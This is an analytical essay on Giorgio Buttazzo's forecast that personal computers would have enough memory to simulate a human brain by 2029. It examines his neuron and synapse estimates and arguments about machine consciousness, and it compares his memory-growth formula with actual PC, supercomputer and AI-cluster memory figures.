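# Giorgio Buttazzo's prediction that computers would match the human brain's memory by 2029

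## What Buttazzo predicted and where he published it

In 2000 the Italian computer engineer Giorgio Buttazzo calculated that by 2029 a typical personal computer would have enough memory to simulate a human brain. He was asking when a machine might become conscious, and he assumed that a conscious machine would need at least that much memory. He extrapolated memory, not processing speed, and gave no year for a conscious machine. Summaries often misreport the prediction as a forecast about computing power or as the year of the first conscious machine.

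Buttazzo's field is real-time systems, which are computers that must deliver each result before a deadline, such as train controllers. He also works on robotics and neural networks. According to his RETIS Lab biography, he was an associate professor at the University of Pavia from 1998 to 2005 and is now a full professor at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa.

The fullest early version is Buttazzo's *Artificial Consciousness* (2001), a seven-page article in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. Most of the article discusses reasons people give for thinking that no machine could ever be conscious, rather than the 2029 prediction. One is that a computer works automatically, like a washing machine, and so cannot have emotions or free will. Buttazzo answers that each neuron also responds to its inputs by fixed laws, yet people feel happiness and love. To those who think only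 living tissue can be conscious, he offers a comparison from Gregory Paul and Earl Cox's book *Beyond Humanity*, that aircraft fly although they are not made of the same materials as birds. He rejects the idea of a mind separate from the brain, partly because it does not explain how such a mind could move the atoms in a nerve cell. He concedes that if consciousness comes from divine intervention, no artificial system can have it, and he does not argue against that belief.

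Buttazzo uses "self-awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably to mean a being's consciousness of itself. He distinguishes this from intelligence, which shows in behaviour and can therefore be tested, whereas self-awareness is an internal state that only its possessor can verify. He thinks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess intelligently but understood it no better than a television understands its pictures. It follows that even if a machine matched people at every task, in 2029 or any other year, no test could confirm that it was self-aware, though it would be easy to check how much memory it had.

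### The argument

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. An artificial neural network is a program that imitates this arrangement, with simple units in place of neurons and a stored number for the strength of each connection. RAM, or random-access memory, is the fast working memory that a computer's processor reads and writes directly. Its size is measured in bytes, each made up of eight binary digits. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 10^15 bytes.

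With those in hand, Buttazzo's argument has three premises:

1. To become self-aware, a neural network must be at least as complex as the human brain.
2. Simulating the human brain takes about 5 million gigabytes of RAM, or 5 petabytes.
3. The RAM of a typical personal computer grows tenfold every four years, and will go on growing at that rate.

So a typical personal computer reaches the required memory in 2029.

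Buttazzo defends the first premise briefly. Less complex brains, he writes, do not appear to produce conscious thought. He therefore treats consciousness as a step function of brain complexity, absent below a threshold and present above it, with the human brain marking the threshold. He compares the brain to an ant colony, which builds a nest even though no single ant has the plan. Similarly, he thinks consciousness belongs to no single neuron and emerges from the cooperation of neurons once the system reaches "a sufficiently organized complexity". This is a reason to expect some threshold, but not to place it at the human brain. The word "organized" also raises a problem for his next step, where he asks how much memory it would take to replicate the brain's complexity, because the amount of memory doesn't measure how a system's parts fit together.

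For his second premise, Buttazzo multiplies 10^12 neurons (more than ten times the number neuroscientists now accept) by an average of 1,000 synapses each to get 10^15 synapses. He represents each synapse by one 4-byte floating-point number, the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part, so the synapses need 4 × 10^15 bytes, or 4 million gigabytes. He rounds this up to 5 million to leave room for the outputs of the neurons and "other internal brain states". The extra million gigabytes looks like a guess. It allows 1,000 bytes per neuron, enough for 250 more numbers, and he does not say what they would record.

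For the third premise he plots the typical RAM of personal computers from 1980 to 2000 and fits a line to it:

bytes = 10^((year − 1966)/4)

The formula gives 1 megabyte (a million bytes) for 1990 and 100 megabytes for 1998. The year 1966 has no historical meaning here. It is where the line, carried backwards, comes down to a single byte. Turned round, the formula gives the year in which a typical computer has a given amount of memory:

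year = 1966 + 4 log10(bytes)

The logarithm of 5 × 10^15 is 15.699. Four times that is 62.8, and adding 1966 gives 2028.8, which Buttazzo reports as 2029.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the memory, large errors in the brain estimate change the predicted date only slightly. The date would be four years later if the brain needs ten times as much memory as he thinks, and about fourteen months earlier if it needs half as much. An error in the growth rate matters far more because it compounds over three decades.

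Buttazzo expects the complaint that he is extrapolating mindlessly, and he replies with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which he puts at 18 months. But his memory trend is steeper than Moore's law, since tenfold growth every four years means doubling about every fourteen and a half months. Starting from 100 megabytes in 1998 and doubling every 18 months, a personal computer would reach 5 petabytes in 2036. He also reports the chip companies' estimate that Moore's law would last another 15 to 20 years, which would end it around 2020. On his formula, memory would still have to grow about 160-fold after that. For the remaining years he relies on technologies then in research, such as three-dimensional chips, optical computing and quantum computing. He adds that computing had grown exponentially through several earlier kinds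 of hardware, with a new one arriving whenever the old one reached its limits, a point he takes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Personal-computer memory has fallen far behind his formula, which gives one petabyte for 2026.

### What the date means

Buttazzo says explicitly that his date marks when computers would meet a necessary condition for self-awareness, which may not be enough to produce it. He calls any attempt to predict when a computer will become self-aware hazardous, and offers the memory calculation as the part of the question that can be worked out. A computer with millions of gigabytes of RAM, he writes, would not be guaranteed to be self-aware. That would also depend on progress in the theory of neural networks and in the biology of the mind, and he does not think a precise estimate is possible for either.

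On a strict reading, 2029 is a lower limit. If the premises hold, nobody should expect a self-aware personal computer before that year, and one might never come. The calculation estimates only when a personal computer would have enough memory, and the restriction to personal computers matters more than Buttazzo allows. He notes that they are not the most powerful machines available, that a network of computers could pool its memory, and that a computer can use its hard disk as an extension of RAM (virtual memory), but he argues that such changes could bring the date forward by only a few years. By his own formula, however, memory grows tenfold every four years, so a machine with a thousand times the memory of a personal computer would meet the condition twelve years earlier, around 2017.

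### Why memory and not speed

Buttazzo counts only bytes of memory, though a simulated brain also needs a processor, and an attempt to match the brain could reasonably start with its speed. He never explicitly says why. The most likely reason is in a later passage of the 2001 article, where he asks whether consciousness depends on the response time of the computing parts.

Buttazzo leans towards thinking that self-awareness does not depend on the brain's speed, though he finds it hard to say because nobody can change that speed to find out. He draws an analogy with his own field, real-time control systems, where speed decides whether a result arrives soon enough to be useful but should not alter the result itself. A different neural speed would likewise change how a being perceives time and "perhaps would not prevent us from being self-aware". If all our neurons slowed down together, he suggests,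 the world would look like a film running too fast, and we would probably not survive, since the events that matter for survival happen within tenths of a second. A faster brain would have the opposite experience. Neurons respond within a few milliseconds and electronic circuits within a few nanoseconds, a million times faster, so the world might seem very slow to a conscious machine. He adds that a hand trying to swat a fly may appear to the fly in slow motion.

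If he is right, a computer that took a year to simulate one second of brain activity could still be conscious, only very slowly. Consciousness would then require no minimum processing speed, but it would still require enough memory, because a machine cannot simulate synapses it has no room to store.

The same reasoning makes it harder to justify counting only RAM. A hard disk's main drawback is that it is slow, so if slowness does not prevent consciousness, disk space should count as well. Counting a disk with a hundred times the capacity of the computer's RAM would bring the predicted date forward by eight years. Buttazzo mentions both disks and speed but does not connect them.

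### The versions from 2000 to 2008

The calculation first appeared in *Can a Machine Ever Become Self-aware?* (Buttazzo, 2000), written for a book about films that accompanied a retrospective on artificial humans at that year's Berlin International Film Festival. It uses the same premises and formula as the 2001 version, but allows 8 million gigabytes for the whole brain, twice what the synapses need, instead of 5 million. Both versions give 2029 as the answer, although the formula gives 2029.6 for 8 million gigabytes. To get 2029 in both, Buttazzo has to drop the fraction in 2000 and round to the nearest year in 2001. The argument does not depend on this small discrepancy. He gives no reason for changing the figure, and in the essay he introduces it with "Let us say", so he probably did not hold it firmly.

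The essay doesn't discuss the brain's speed, so Buttazzo was counting memory before he published any argument for leaving speed out. He also writes that everybody agrees a computer based on classical processing can never become self-aware, and asks whether the same is true of a neural network. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because the personal computers whose memory he was plotting were classical machines. In 2001 he addressed the problem directly. He conceded that a simulated thunderstorm is not a thunderstorm, but argued that a neural network processes information and so does a simulation of one, just as a calculator program does the same job as a pocket calculator. An ordinary sequential computer could therefore be conscious if it ran the right network. The RAM of a personal computer is relevant to machine consciousness only if this argument holds.

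The film that interested Buttazzo most was James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), in which a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. His 2000 essay opens with what he presents as a quotation from the film, saying that Skynet becomes self-aware in Los Angeles in 2029, and he calls his result "an interesting coincidence" with that date. In the film, however, Skynet becomes self-aware 32 years earlier, on the day of the nuclear attack that begins the war. According to the plot summary in Filmsite's *Terminator 2* review, the narrator dates the attack to 29 August 1997, and the title card "Los Angeles 2029 A.D." appears over scenes of the war already under way. SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 2* entry gives the same years for the attack and the war. Buttazzo's 2001 article correctly describes the scene as a war set in 2029 and omits the remark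 about a coincidence.

He repeated the remark in March 2002 in an Italian version with the 2001 figures. He titled the section on the forecast "Una previsione azzardata" ("a risky prediction").

Buttazzo had moved to Sant'Anna by the time he published *Artificial consciousness* (Buttazzo, 2008) in the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. He now distinguished weak artificial consciousness, a program that imitates the behaviour of a conscious being, from strong artificial consciousness, a machine that really is conscious, and said that he meant the strong kind. He repeated the figure of 5 million gigabytes, the formula and the year 2029. He also still described the growth of RAM as that of "the last 20 years", the phrase he had used in 2000. His formula gives a typical machine of 2008 about 32 gigabytes of RAM, but he did not compare that with the computers then on sale.

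In the summary of the 2008 paper, Buttazzo shifts the emphasis away from memory. He writes that machine self-awareness could be a matter of time, namely the time it takes to understand how the brain works, model it mathematically and build a system that follows the model. In the conclusion, he reports that many scientists expect computers to reach the complexity of the brain around 2030, and he links that moment to the "technological singularity", the futurists' term for a point at which machines overtake human intelligence and transform human life. A reader who saw only the conclusion could easily mistake the date for a stronger claim than he had made in the calculation. He returned to the forecast in 2023.

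## How much memory a conscious machine would need

Buttazzo's estimate that a self-aware computer would need at least 5 petabytes of memory depends on two assumptions. The first is that no network simpler than the human brain can be self-aware, and the second is that a program simulating a conscious network would also be conscious. Buttazzo argues for each in a few sentences. His count of neurons, synapses and bytes is easier to check than either assumption.

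### The threshold

Buttazzo's step function implies that a brain as complex as ours is enough for consciousness and that anything less complex is not. Humans are evidence that a brain of our size can be conscious, although size alone isn't enough, because general anaesthesia removes consciousness and leaves the synapses in place. But the forecast depends on the second claim, and our own consciousness is no evidence for that.

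Buttazzo means a being's consciousness of itself, so the most relevant animal evidence is self-recognition. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. When they woke and looked in a mirror, they touched the marks. Researchers have since reported similar behaviour in an Asian elephant, in magpies and in a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, though a later team failed to repeat the magpie result. An animal that touches the mark has connected the reflection with its own body, but that may fall well short of thinking about itself. Still, these experiments are more evidence than Buttazzo gives for the opposite view, that consciousness needs as much memory as a human brain has.

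Many researchers now think consciousness in a broader sense is common among animals. In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Its signatories see strong scientific support for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They count any experience, such as pain, as conscious. Buttazzo could reply that he means something narrower, since he wrote in 2002 that simpler animal brains seem unable to produce conscious thoughts "in the sense intended in this article".

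That answers the declaration, but it doesn't account for the chimpanzees unless he defines self-awareness so narrowly that only humans qualify. The human brain would then be the threshold by definition. But that wouldn't mean a machine needs as many connections as we have, because we can't tell from a single example of a self-aware brain how much of it is necessary.

In *Would a Digital Brain Have a Mind?* (2002), a reply to Buttazzo in the same magazine, Neville Holmes treats awareness as a matter of degree. He argues that a fly is aware to the extent that it can dodge a swat. He compares human consciousness to a processor working with its cache, the small, fast memory that holds the data in current use, and concludes that in this sense any computer with a cache is already conscious. This is a very undemanding sense of the word, but it shows how much the memory requirement depends on how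 one defines consciousness.

Buttazzo also measures complexity by counting neurons and synapses, but the human brain does not have the most neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion, roughly three times as many as a person. If the total number of neurons is the right measure, elephants are further above the threshold than we are. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that mainly coordinates movement. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has fewer than 6 billion, against about 16 billion in the human cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024). Neuron counts are a doubtful guide even to intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) cites evidence that guppies bred for larger brains perform better, but also a study of laboratory mice that found no link between performance and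 neuron numbers, and it describes the evidence in primates as ambiguous.

The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the neurons in the human brain, and a few people are born without one. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she was married with a daughter, and nobody would doubt that she was conscious. If complexity means the number of neurons, her case nearly refutes the claim that consciousness requires at least the complexity of a normal human brain. Her case is weaker evidence if complexity means the number of synapses, because most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells that receive only about four inputs each. She therefore lacked a much smaller share of the usual synapses than of the usual neurons.

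### Simulating a brain and having one

Even if Buttazzo is right about the threshold, he still has to show that a simulated network would be conscious. He compares it to a calculator program, which does the same job as a pocket calculator. The comparison works for arithmetic because a program that shows 12 for 7 + 5 has added. But Buttazzo himself calls consciousness an internal state that no test of behaviour can reveal, so he can't infer it from a simulated brain producing the same outputs as a real one. He also needs the claim that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever machine carries it out, which philosophers call computational functionalism.

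The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), doubts that claim and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Engineers separate a computer's software from its hardware so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. Seth finds no such separation in the brain. Some of the electrical spikes that neurons use for signalling, for example, also help protect the cell from damaging by-products of its own metabolism. He also points out that ordinary digital computation depends on the order of steps, not on how long they take. Buttazzo relied on this when he set processing speed aside. If consciousness depends on fine timing or on continuous electrical fields, a brain simulated in slow motion might not be conscious.

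Defenders of computational functionalism often reply with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that responded to every input exactly as the originals did. The person would behave as before, and it is hard to believe that consciousness would vanish partway through. Seth answers that the argument is circular and that the parts may be impossible to build. Neurons also communicate through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, and a silicon part would have to detect it in too many places to be workable. He accepts that such objections make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

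Such difficulties are a weaker objection to a simulation, because a programmer could also simulate the nitric oxide, using more memory. But simulated metabolism is not metabolism, just as a simulated thunderstorm, as Buttazzo admits, is not a thunderstorm. The disagreement is over whether consciousness is more like arithmetic, which a computer can actually do, or more like weather, which it can only simulate. The calculator example doesn't settle this. If Seth is right, no amount of RAM would make an ordinary computer conscious.

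RAM may not be necessary. Holmes suggested building the network out of analogue circuits, which work with continuously varying signals, and thought this might make the date much earlier. Such a machine could store the strength of each connection in the circuit itself. Buttazzo's condition therefore applies only to machines that simulate neurons on a conventional computer.

### Neurons, synapses and bytes

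For a machine of that kind, Buttazzo's count was 10^12 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 4 bytes, plus a petabyte for everything else.

Buttazzo's number of neurons is certainly too high. Goriely (2024) reports in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that published estimates ran from 3 billion in 1895 to a "puzzling" 1 trillion in 1981, and had settled at 100 billion by about 1991, ten years before Buttazzo's article. Neuroscientists now quote 86 billion, a figure from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely calculates that such a small sample supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five women's brains, and its data give a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference.

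Buttazzo's figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron may be too low, which would partly cancel the error. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published figures from 1,000 to 15,000, and an average of nearly 30,000 in one sample of cortex. With 86 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each would make about 10^14 in total and 10,000 each nearly 10^15, so Buttazzo's total is at the high end of the plausible range. Nowinski halves his totals because each synapse joins two neurons and can be counted twice when each neuron's connections are added up. Buttazzo doesn't halve his, which is correct only if his figure includes only incoming or only outgoing connections.

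Four bytes, or 32 bits, is also more than a synapse's strength seems to need. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied pairs of synapses formed where one neuron's output fibre meets the same branch of another neuron twice. The pairs came from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The two synapses in a pair share a history of activity, so they should have the same strength, and any difference between them shows how precisely the brain sets it. Using synapse size as a measure of strength, the researchers found that sizes were nearly identical within 17 such pairs but varied 60-fold across the whole sample. That allows about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. In 2024 several of the same researchers reanalysed the data by another method and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

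These measurements come from a tiny piece of one region in rats. But in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cite theoretical estimates of 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse, and some of the whole-brain calculations they list allow 8 bits, or one byte. One byte would therefore probably be enough to record a synapse's strength at one moment. A simulation that learns might need more, because rounding can erase small changes before they add up.

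Buttazzo's larger omission is the wiring, because his 4 bytes record how strong a connection is but not which neurons it joins. Many artificial networks avoid the problem by connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so that a number's place in the table identifies its connection. A brain is much more sparsely connected, so nearly all of the 10^24 entries in a table of every possible pair among 10^12 neurons would be empty. It takes far less memory to list each neuron's incoming synapses and store, beside each strength, the address of the neuron at the other end. Identifying one neuron among 10^12 takes about 40 bits, or 5 bytes. For 10^15 synapses, the addresses add 5 petabytes and more than double his total.

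The addresses may also be part of what the brain has learned. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) explains that a synapse can store information in its location as well as its strength, because the brain can grow new connections. Nowinski's simplest map of the human brain records only which neurons and terminals each synapse joins, not its strength. It takes 14 bytes per synapse, or between 0.6 and 6 petabytes for 86 billion neurons.

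A program can avoid storing a network's wiring by regenerating it as needed, but this makes the program slow. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap describes a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. His program generated the connections each time it needed them, and took 50 days to simulate one second. Buttazzo thinks a slow machine might still be conscious, so the simulation challenges his claim that a network of this size needs petabytes of memory. His best defence is that Izhikevich could regenerate the connections because he had invented them. Nobody has a short formula for the wiring of a real brain, and a network that learns has to store its changes.

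### More detailed simulations

Buttazzo's network is simple, and Holmes objected that real neurons do much more than add up their inputs. The timing of signals at different synapses matters, and glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell) and hormones also send signals. Each of these could increase the memory needed.

In a Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory needed to simulate a human brain at several levels of detail. A network of spiking neurons needs 8 petabytes, with 4 bytes per connection for the wiring and 4 for its changing state. A model that divides neurons into small electrical compartments needs 10 petabytes. Adding 100 chemicals for each of 10^16 compartments raises this to 1,000 petabytes, and tracking individual molecules would take about 3 × 10^26 bytes. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which level would be enough, though they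 thought the electrical compartment model might be.

Schons, Zanichelli and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They estimate that simulating a human brain with five electrical compartments per neuron would need a computing cluster close in capability to the largest AI clusters. Their model leaves out glial cells and long-term synaptic changes, so it could not form new memories. The announcement of their report, *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, supports Buttazzo's choice to count memory, since it lists memory capacity among the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

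To illustrate the uncertainty, Schons and colleagues repeat the 2008 roadmap's range of 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The upper figure appears to be a slip. Sandberg and Bostrom describe it as 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. That is less than three times Buttazzo's estimate. The main uncertainty is whether a simulation must include the brain's chemistry.

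### The effect on the date

The table applies Buttazzo's trend formula to some of these requirements. It includes the mouse in case the threshold is far below the human brain's memory. According to the roadmap, a mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human.

| What the computer must store | Bytes | Year by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse brain, at 0.1% of Buttazzo's total | 5 × 10^12 | 2017 |
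| 10^14 synapses, 1 byte each | 10^14 | 2022 |
| 10^14 synapses, 4 bytes each | 4 × 10^14 | 2024 |
| Buttazzo's estimate (2001) | 5 × 10^15 | 2029 |
| Buttazzo's estimate plus addresses | 10^16 | 2030 |
| Electrical compartments and their chemistry | 10^18 | 2038 |
| Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2072 |

Multiplying the memory requirement by a factor of k moves the date by 4 log10(k) years, so the requirement would have to be off by a factor of more than 300 to move the date by ten years. The chemical model needs 200,000 times as much memory as the mouse brain, but its date is only 21 years later.

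Overestimating the memory needed would harm the prediction more than underestimating it. If the brain needs more memory than Buttazzo thinks, 2029 is still a valid lower limit, though a later date would be more informative. If 4 × 10^14 bytes are enough, a personal computer on his trend would have met the condition in 2024, so 2029 is not a lower limit.

The shifts in the predicted date are also small only if memory keeps growing quickly. If it grows tenfold every four years, the date differs by about 14 years depending on whether the brain needs 4 × 10^14 or 10^18 bytes. If tenfold growth took 20 years, the difference would be 68 years.

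## The growth of computer memory, predicted and actual

Buttazzo's date depends more on how fast memory grows than on how much is needed to match the brain, and the memory of personal computers has grown far more slowly than he expected. His formula puts the RAM of a typical machine in 2026 at one million gigabytes, but the real figure is about 16 gigabytes.

### The data behind the trend

Buttazzo supports the third premise only with a graph of typical personal-computer memory from 1980 to 2000, and he doesn't list the machines or give a source. The only two values he gives in the text, for 1990 and 1998, come from the fitted line, so readers can't use them to check its fit.

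Two well-known computers suggest that the formula overestimates how fast memory grew. For 1982 it gives 10 kilobytes, but the Commodore 64, a home computer that went on sale that year, had 64 kilobytes. For 1998 it gives 100 megabytes, but Apple's first iMac had 32 megabytes. From one machine to the other, memory grew 512-fold in 16 years, or tenfold every 5.9 years.

Two hand-picked machines are weak evidence, but the market research firm IHS iSuppli found almost exactly the same rate. Evertiq's *Growth of DRAM content in PCs slows* reports the firm's estimate that the memory in an average new PC grew 48% a year from 1985 to 2009, which is also tenfold every 5.9 years. (DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the type of chip used for RAM in computers.) Buttazzo's trend requires 78% a year. The iSuppli period runs nine years past the end of his data, but growth in the early 2000s was still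 40 to 45% a year, too fast for the overall average to be only 48% if memory had grown 78% a year before 2000. So he probably overestimated the growth rate even for the years he plotted.

His rate is also faster than Moore's law, which he cites to support it. A computer's memory can grow faster than the capacity of each chip for a while if manufacturers fit more chips and customers pay for them, but that gets expensive over three decades. Doubling every 18 months, the rate he quotes for transistors, would put the date at 2036, and doubling every two years, Gordon Moore's own figure from 1975, would put it at 2049.

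### Personal computers in 2008 and 2026

When Buttazzo reprinted the formula in 2008, it gave about 32 gigabytes for that year, but the real figure was about 2. According to Evertiq's *Growth of DRAM content in notebook PCs decelerates* (2011), iSuppli expected the average notebook of 2011 to have 4 gigabytes, 25% more than the year before. Working back from that figure with iSuppli's growth rates for PCs in general gives 1.9 gigabytes for 2008.

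Other figures from the time are similar. GamesRadar's *Steam survey results expose the state of PC hardware*, from about 2008, reports that 38% of surveyed users of the online games shop Steam had at least 2 gigabytes of memory and 30% had 1. DRAMeXchange's *Persistent NB shipments growth expected to help digesting some capacity* (January 2008) forecast 3 to 4 gigabytes for high-end machines. The formula's prediction was therefore already about 16 times too high. Most PCs in 2008 also ran 32-bit versions of Windows, which could use no more than 4 gigabytes however much the owner installed.

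For 2026, 16 gigabytes is a reasonable figure for a typical PC, and the trend is downwards. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops*, from November, reports that the share of gamers with 32 gigabytes or more has fallen while the shares with 8 and 16 have risen. Gamers' PCs probably have more memory than most people's. Club386's *8GB laptops may become the new norm, due to RAM shortage* reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects 8 gigabytes to become the standard for mid-range laptops again.

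A machine with 16 gigabytes has 1/62,500 of the memory that the formula gives. Since 1998 the memory of a typical PC has grown about 160-fold, or 20% a year. Since 2008 it has grown only eightfold, doubling every six years. The table shows when a typical PC would reach 5 petabytes at each rate. Every row starts from 100 megabytes in 1998 except the last, which starts from 2 gigabytes in 2008.

| Growth rate | Time to grow tenfold | Year of 5 petabytes |
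|---|---|---|
| Buttazzo's formula | 4 years | 2029 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 5 years | 2036 |
| 48% a year, iSuppli's average for 1985 to 2009 | 5.9 years | 2043 |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 2049 |
| Actual growth from 1998 to 2026 | 12.7 years | 2096 |
| Actual growth from 2008 to 2026 | 20 years | 2135 |

The last two dates are not reliable forecasts, because they extrapolate much further than Buttazzo did. They also depend on how much memory we consider typical for 2026. Using 32 gigabytes instead of 16 moves the date from 2096 to 2084, and using 8 moves it to 2111, but no reasonable choice brings it near 2029.

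### Why growth slowed

The slowdown began when demand for more memory weakened. According to iSuppli figures in Electronics360's *Growth Decelerates in DRAM Loading for PCs as Memory Requirements Change* (2013), growth in memory per PC fell from 56.1% in 2007 to 21.4% in 2012. New versions of Windows had usually needed more memory than the last, but neither Windows 7 nor Windows 8 needed more than its predecessor. On desktops, memory had become less of a bottleneck, so adding more improved performance less. Laptop makers also had to consider limited space and battery life. Windows 11, released in 2021, still requires only 4 gigabytes.

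Buttazzo did not consider this kind of failure. He asked whether engineers could keep making denser hardware, but a typical PC has only as much memory as its buyers will pay for, and most have no use for a petabyte. Someone who wanted to simulate a brain would have a use for one, but the formula describes what ordinary customers buy.

The price of memory also began to fall more slowly. The research group AI Impacts (2020) found that the price per gigabyte had fallen about 36% a year over the long run, or tenfold every 5.1 years, but only 15% a year from 2010. Even the faster rate was too slow for Buttazzo's forecast. If memory per PC grew tenfold every four years while the price per gigabyte fell tenfold every 5.1, buyers would spend nearly 50 times as much on memory per PC in 2029 as in 1998.

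Prices have fallen more slowly partly because denser memory chips are harder to manufacture. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers fit more cells on a chip by making them narrower, but each capacitor must still hold enough charge for the circuits to detect. They have therefore made the capacitors taller, and columns many times taller than they are wide are hard to make. In the 1980s and 1990s the capacity of a memory chip quadrupled about every three years. The chip with the lowest price per bit held 4 gigabits in 2013, according to Electronics360, and the standard chip in PCs now holds 16, so the latest quadrupling took about 13 years.

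Then prices began to rise in 2025. IDC (2025), a market research firm, attributes the shortage partly to memory makers moving production from consumer devices to AI data centres. TrendForce estimates that data centres will take 70% of the memory chips made in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade*. IDC (2026) expected some manufacturers to respond by putting less RAM in new PCs.

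An AFP story, *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026), reports that the price of 16 gigabytes of RAM at a Hong Kong computer shop had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500. At that price, Buttazzo's 5 petabytes would cost about US$60 million, up from US$12–16 million before the shortage. Samsung's chief financial officer expects supply to get tighter in 2027 and stay tight through 2028, so typical PC memory is unlikely to grow much before 2029.

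### Three-dimensional chips, light and qubits

Buttazzo answered the charge of "mindless extrapolation" by saying that new hardware had always taken over in time, and that three-dimensional chips, optical computing or quantum computing could be next. In his 2008 version, he accepted that Moore's law would end, since it doesn't apply to machines without silicon chips, but he still expected computing power to keep growing exponentially.

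The earlier successions that this reply relies on are evidence about computing power, but his forecast is about memory. Computers have used DRAM for their main memory since the 1970s, and nothing has replaced it. Intel and Micron came closest with 3D XPoint, a new type of memory cell that they announced in 2015. Intel sold it under the name Optane in modules of up to 512 gigabytes, but found too few customers and dropped it in 2022.

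Of the three technologies he named, only three-dimensional chips have added much memory. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips joined by vertical wires and placed beside the processor. In 2016 Nvidia's leading data-centre processor had 16 gigabytes of it, and in 2025 the company's best had 288. That is tenfold growth about every seven years, much faster than in PCs but well below Buttazzo's rate. Manufacturers also stack the cells of flash memory, which computers use for long-term storage, and the number of layers has grown from 24 in 2013 to more than 300.

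Stacking does less to make RAM cheaper, because each layer of HBM is another chip that has to be made. Micron has said that HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Production has moved away from PCs because AI companies are willing to pay for HBM. Stacking, the only technology on Buttazzo's list that has worked, is therefore part of the reason PC memory has stalled.

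Optical computing has added almost nothing to computer memory. Data centres use light to carry data between machines, but they still store it in electronic memory. A quantum computer with 50 qubits (its basic units) can't store a separate connection strength for each of the 10^15 synapses in Buttazzo's count. Describing the state of the qubits takes about 10^15 numbers, but measuring them gives only 50 bits.

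### The largest machines

Buttazzo claimed that using top machines, networks or hard disks would bring the date forward by only a few years. Supercomputers of the time already contradicted this. ASCI White, the fastest in 2000, had about 6 terabytes (6,000 gigabytes) of memory, nearly 20,000 times what his formula gives for a PC of that year. At his growth rate, a machine of that class would have reached 5 petabytes around 2012, 17 years before 2029.

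Fugaku, at the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, seems to have been the first supercomputer to pass 5 petabytes of RAM, in 2020. Its 158,976 processors have 32 gigabytes each, or 5.1 petabytes in total. Summit, the American machine it replaced as the world's fastest, had 2.8 petabytes. Large internet companies may have passed 5 petabytes in a single data centre earlier, but they don't publish such figures. From ASCI White to Fugaku, the memory of the fastest machines grew tenfold about every seven years.

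Frontier, which opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2022, has more than 9 petabytes of memory. El Capitan, which ranked first among supercomputers in November 2024, has a little over 5, partly because its general-purpose and graphics processors share one pool of memory, while Frontier's have separate pools. AI clusters have even more memory. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI reported that its Colossus cluster in Memphis had 150,000 Nvidia H100 processors, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. These have 80, 141 and about 190 gigabytes each, respectively, for a total of roughly 25 petabytes. That is five times Buttazzo's estimate for the brain, or more than twice the estimate if it includes the addresses of the connections.

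Colossus is thousands of computers joined by a network, which Buttazzo allowed for. Each processor reads its own memory much faster than its neighbours', but the delay matters only if consciousness depends on speed. The same is true of the delay in reading from disks. Seagate began selling 30-terabyte hard disks to the public in 2025 for about $600 each, so 5 petabytes took 167 disks and cost about $100,000.

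Buttazzo's condition was met in 2020, nine years early, if it requires only one computer with 5 petabytes of RAM, but it won't be met for decades if it requires that much in a typical PC. He needed the two dates to be close together, because a brain simulation in a government laboratory would be no less conscious than one on a PC.

### Brain-scale simulations

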